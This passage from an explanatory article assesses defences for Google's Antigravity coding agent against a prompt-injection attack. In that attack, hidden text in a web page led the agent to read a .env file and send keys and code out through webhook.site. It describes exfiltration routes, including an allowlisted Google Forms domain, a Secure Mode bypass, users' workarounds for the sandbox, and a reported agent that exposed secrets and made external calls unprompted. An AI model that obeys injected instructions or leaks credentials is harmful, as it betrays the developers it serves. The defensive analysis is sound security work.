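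The approval prompt also has to show what the developer is approving. In mid-2026 Google changed Antigravity CLI, the terminal version of the tool, to show a multi-part command in full when any part needs approval (*github google-antigravity/antigravity-cli 1.1.7*). The change suggests that developers had sometimes been approving commands they could see only in part.

Command approval would have done much less to protect the private code. Gemini could read the code without the terminal, and the browser could open an approved site without further permission. Gemini used a terminal script to encode the stolen text, but a language model can often do that itself, so the code might still have leaked even if the developer had refused every command.

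### Protecting the keys

A sandbox protects the keys more firmly because the operating system enforces limits on what a program can read, write or connect to. *Sandboxing*, from the code editor Zed, says this protection "does not rely on an agent following a particular set of instructions". With a sandbox, the operating system would have blocked access to the .env file even if Gemini had still decided to print it, as it did in the demonstration.

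Google later added a terminal sandbox to Antigravity, and on macOS it blocks files listed in the project's main .gitignore file. *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)*, a user complaint, describes a Python script that failed with "Operation not permitted" because the project's own copy of Python was in a folder on the list. The sandbox also blocked logs, temporary data and the folder where JavaScript projects keep downloaded packages. A second user's agent could no longer run certain tests, so the user ran them by hand and pasted the results back.

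Under the first user's settings, the sandbox stopped the terminal from reading the listed files but the file-reading tool could still open them, the reverse of the gap that PromptArmor had found. The user pointed out that the restriction made little sense as protection for credentials, since the agent could still read the files directly.

One user suggested getting work done by commenting out the .gitignore file between commits (saved sets of changes in Git), or by moving its entries into subfolders, where the sandbox didn't look. Both workarounds would expose the .env file again if its entry were commented out or moved too. A second user tried the .gitignore workaround and still couldn't reach the downloaded packages. Someone replying on Google's forum promised to file a feature request.

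A separate list for secrets would remove much of this drawback, but an agent that runs the application inside the sandbox may still need the keys there, because applications often read their .env file when they start. Willison accepts that a coding agent may see credentials, and recommends that those credentials belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits.

Such keys would not have stopped any step of PromptArmor's attack, but they would have given the attacker access only to a test account with a spending limit. The developer would also have to keep real customer data out of that account, since a spending limit doesn't stop an intruder from copying files. This is the only one of the six defences that still helps after all the others have failed, though it doesn't protect the code.

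### Stopping the data from leaving

If webhook.site had not been on the allowlist, the browser would have paused and offered the developer an "always allow" button, as Google's documentation describes. With a shorter allowlist, the developer therefore has to approve more visits that would otherwise be automatic. Clicking that button also approves the site for future visits. One user, in *Browser Allow List not available*, had added hundreds of addresses by hand and wanted a way to add more in bulk. Few people would check a list that long for sites an attacker could use.

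A site that looks safe can still pass data to an attacker. In January 2026 Willison described an attack on Superhuman AI, an email assistant, in which one malicious email made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails to the attacker. Superhuman had allowed the assistant to load images from docs.google.com, a domain most developers would probably have approved too. Google Forms uses the same domain and can save data that arrives in a web address, so the attacker only needed to create a form.

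Blocking all outside connections would have kept the keys and the code on the developer's computer while the agent worked, but the block would have to cover every tool that can send a request. If Google blocked only the terminal, the agent could still send data through the browser subagent, the URL-reading tool that Embrace The Red described, or the images in the chat window. Zed warns its users that its sandbox covers the agent's terminal and fetch tools but not the agent's other tools.

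The developer in the demonstration had asked for help with an online guide, so a complete network block would have made the task impossible as set. They could have saved the guide first and let the agent work from the copy. The copy would still have contained the hidden text, but the agent would have had no way to send the credentials to the attacker. The editor would still need a connection to Google's model.

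A malicious instruction can also cause a leak after the session ends, because the agent could write code that sends data out when the developer later runs it without the sandbox. According to *github google-antigravity/antigravity-cli 1.1.10*, Google closed one opening of this kind around August 2026 by making a project's .git folder read-only inside the command-line tool's sandbox. That folder can hold scripts that Git runs automatically.

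The best practical protection against this attack for most developers would be a sandbox that hides production keys and a short list of permitted sites that applies to every tool. Developers would still have to be careful about which sites they add, and an attacker could still misuse an approved site.

### What Antigravity offers in late 2026

Antigravity now has some version of most of these controls, but Google's guides still show the sandbox off by default. The blogger DeepakNess quoted early documentation that described the sandbox as "disabled by default" and available only on macOS, with Linux support to follow. DeepakNess turned it on, then turned it off again after repeated prompts for a command to change a folder's owner.

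According to Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI*, as it stood in September 2026, the command-line tool's sandbox is still off by default, but the tool asks before running any command the user hasn't approved in advance. This is stricter than the editor's recommended setting at launch, which let the model decide when to ask. Users can also let commands run inside the sandbox without being asked. Google says the sandbox prevents changes to the computer's files and access to the local network, but PromptArmor's attack needed neither.

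Whether the sandbox would stop data from leaving over the internet depends on its list of permitted sites. According to Agentpedia, a third-party guide that paraphrases Google's documentation, the user's permissions for web addresses also determine which domains the sandbox allows. Willison asked whether a terminal program could have sent the data instead of the browser. With the sandbox on, switching to a terminal program should not let the agent reach a site that the user hasn't permitted.

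Antigravity's most restrictive setting is Secure Mode, which some sources call Strict Mode. According to CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox*, it runs all commands in a sandbox, limits network access and stops the agent from writing outside the working folder. These limits would have made the demonstrated leak much harder, though it is unclear from the article whether the network limit also covers the browser subagent. Lisichkin and his colleagues at Pillar Security found a built-in tool that Secure Mode's checks did not cover, and Google fixed the flaw in February 2026.

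Google tightened Secure Mode again in version 2.1.1, released on 22 June 2026. The agent must now ask before it opens certain sensitive paths. Someone who appears to be on Google's staff mentioned the change in a reply to Erick_Joseph in *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*, and named two of the paths, .vscode and .cache. The .vscode folder needs protection because it holds editor settings, which can include commands to run. But the reply doesn't mention .env files, and the agent asks only in Secure Mode, so there is no good reason to assume that the June change would have protected the keys in PromptArmor's demonstration.

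The standalone Antigravity application, which Google introduced with version 2.0, gives each project its own security settings. A developer can require review of all commands and file access, and list the web addresses the agent may or may not open. According to Google's guide as of November 2026, the browser subagent also asks permission before starting a Chrome session. That prompt might have interrupted the leak, but a developer who expected the agent to test a web page would probably have approved it.

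More recent updates have made permissions easier to manage. Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a permissions picker in the message box from 12 October and, from 9 November, a request for approval before the browser agent downloads a file. The approval request guards against malicious files and would not have affected PromptArmor's attack, which involved no download.

It is unclear whether webhook.site is still on the default allowlist. A security guide on Agentpedia, updated in March 2026, says it is. Bumbii Tech, a Vietnamese-language guide, says the default list contains only localhost, the developer's own computer. Neither is strong evidence, and Google's documentation describes the default list without giving its entries. The list is a text file on the user's computer, so even if Google has removed the entry, people who installed Antigravity earlier may still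 have it. They can delete the line themselves.

### The defaults for companies

Businesses that get Antigravity through Gemini Enterprise, Google's paid AI service for organisations, have a separate set of controls. An administrator can enforce them so that individual developers cannot loosen them. Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings* gave these defaults in August 2026:

| Setting | Default |
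|---|---|
| Access to files outside the working folders | Deny |
| Terminal auto-execution | Always proceed |
| Sandbox | Disabled |
| Browser access | Disabled |
| Allowed web addresses | None listed, and none blocked |
| JavaScript in the browser | Disabled |
| Logging of prompts and responses | Disabled |

"Always proceed" means that commands run in the developer's normal environment without asking for approval. It is looser than the Auto setting PromptArmor used, which left the model to decide whether a command needed approval. The rule on outside files wouldn't have helped, because the .env file was inside the project. With logging off, a company would also have no record of this feature's prompts and responses to consult after a leak.

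"Browser access: Disabled" could mean that the agent cannot use the browser, as the name suggests, or that the company has not switched on its control over the browser. Google Cloud tells administrators to enable the setting "to control external web access" and says that by default "no URLs are blocked", which suggests that "Disabled" means the control is off.

The neighbouring settings don't show which reading is right. According to the same page, setting JavaScript to "Disabled" prevents the agent from running it. In a Google setup guide for MCP servers, administrators enable the setting and then enter a list of approved servers, which would make sense whether enabling it turns on the connections or only the restrictions. The second reading of the browser setting seems more likely, because a statement that no addresses are blocked would be odd if the browser could not open any. An administrator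 would need to test the setting to be sure.

Google Cloud states that the list of allowed addresses applies only to the browser agent. If commands run without approval and outside a sandbox, an agent that cannot use the browser could still send data through a terminal program. A company that wants to prevent this kind of leak has to change the terminal and sandbox settings as well as the browser settings.

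Forum reports show what users fear from permissive settings, but they are weak evidence of what has happened. In August 2026 a user reported, in *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, that an agent told to make a small, urgent repair had revealed secrets and contacted outside services. The user had network access on and approvals set to "Always Accept". The report is unconfirmed, and those settings would have let an agent do this by mistake, without an attacker.

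### Is the problem peculiar to Google?

The webhook.site entry was Google's own mistake, but the other weaknesses are common among coding agents. xAI also ships its coding agent with the sandbox off, according to xAI's *Sandbox*. Turning it on would not necessarily stop a similar leak. The profile meant for normal development lets the agent read files anywhere on the computer and lets the programs it starts use the network. The strict profile, meant for code from strangers, limits reading to the current folder and system files, and blocks the network for any program the agent starts. The agent could still read a .env file in the current folder, so the protection comes from the network block.

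Lisichkin reports that Pillar had earlier found a similar weakness in Cursor, which also failed to check properly what the model passed to a built-in tool. Cursor and Claude Code also have a gap between their file rules and what the terminal can access. Test attacks on Cursor and GitHub Copilot had high success rates, so Google's competitors had not solved prompt injection either.

*Beyond the Payload* found a wide difference between Codex and OpenCode when both ran the same model. This is the most useful measurement for a vendor because it suggests that much of the risk depends on the software around the model, such as its standing instructions and the way it presents outside text. Vendors can change that software without waiting for a model that resists every injection.
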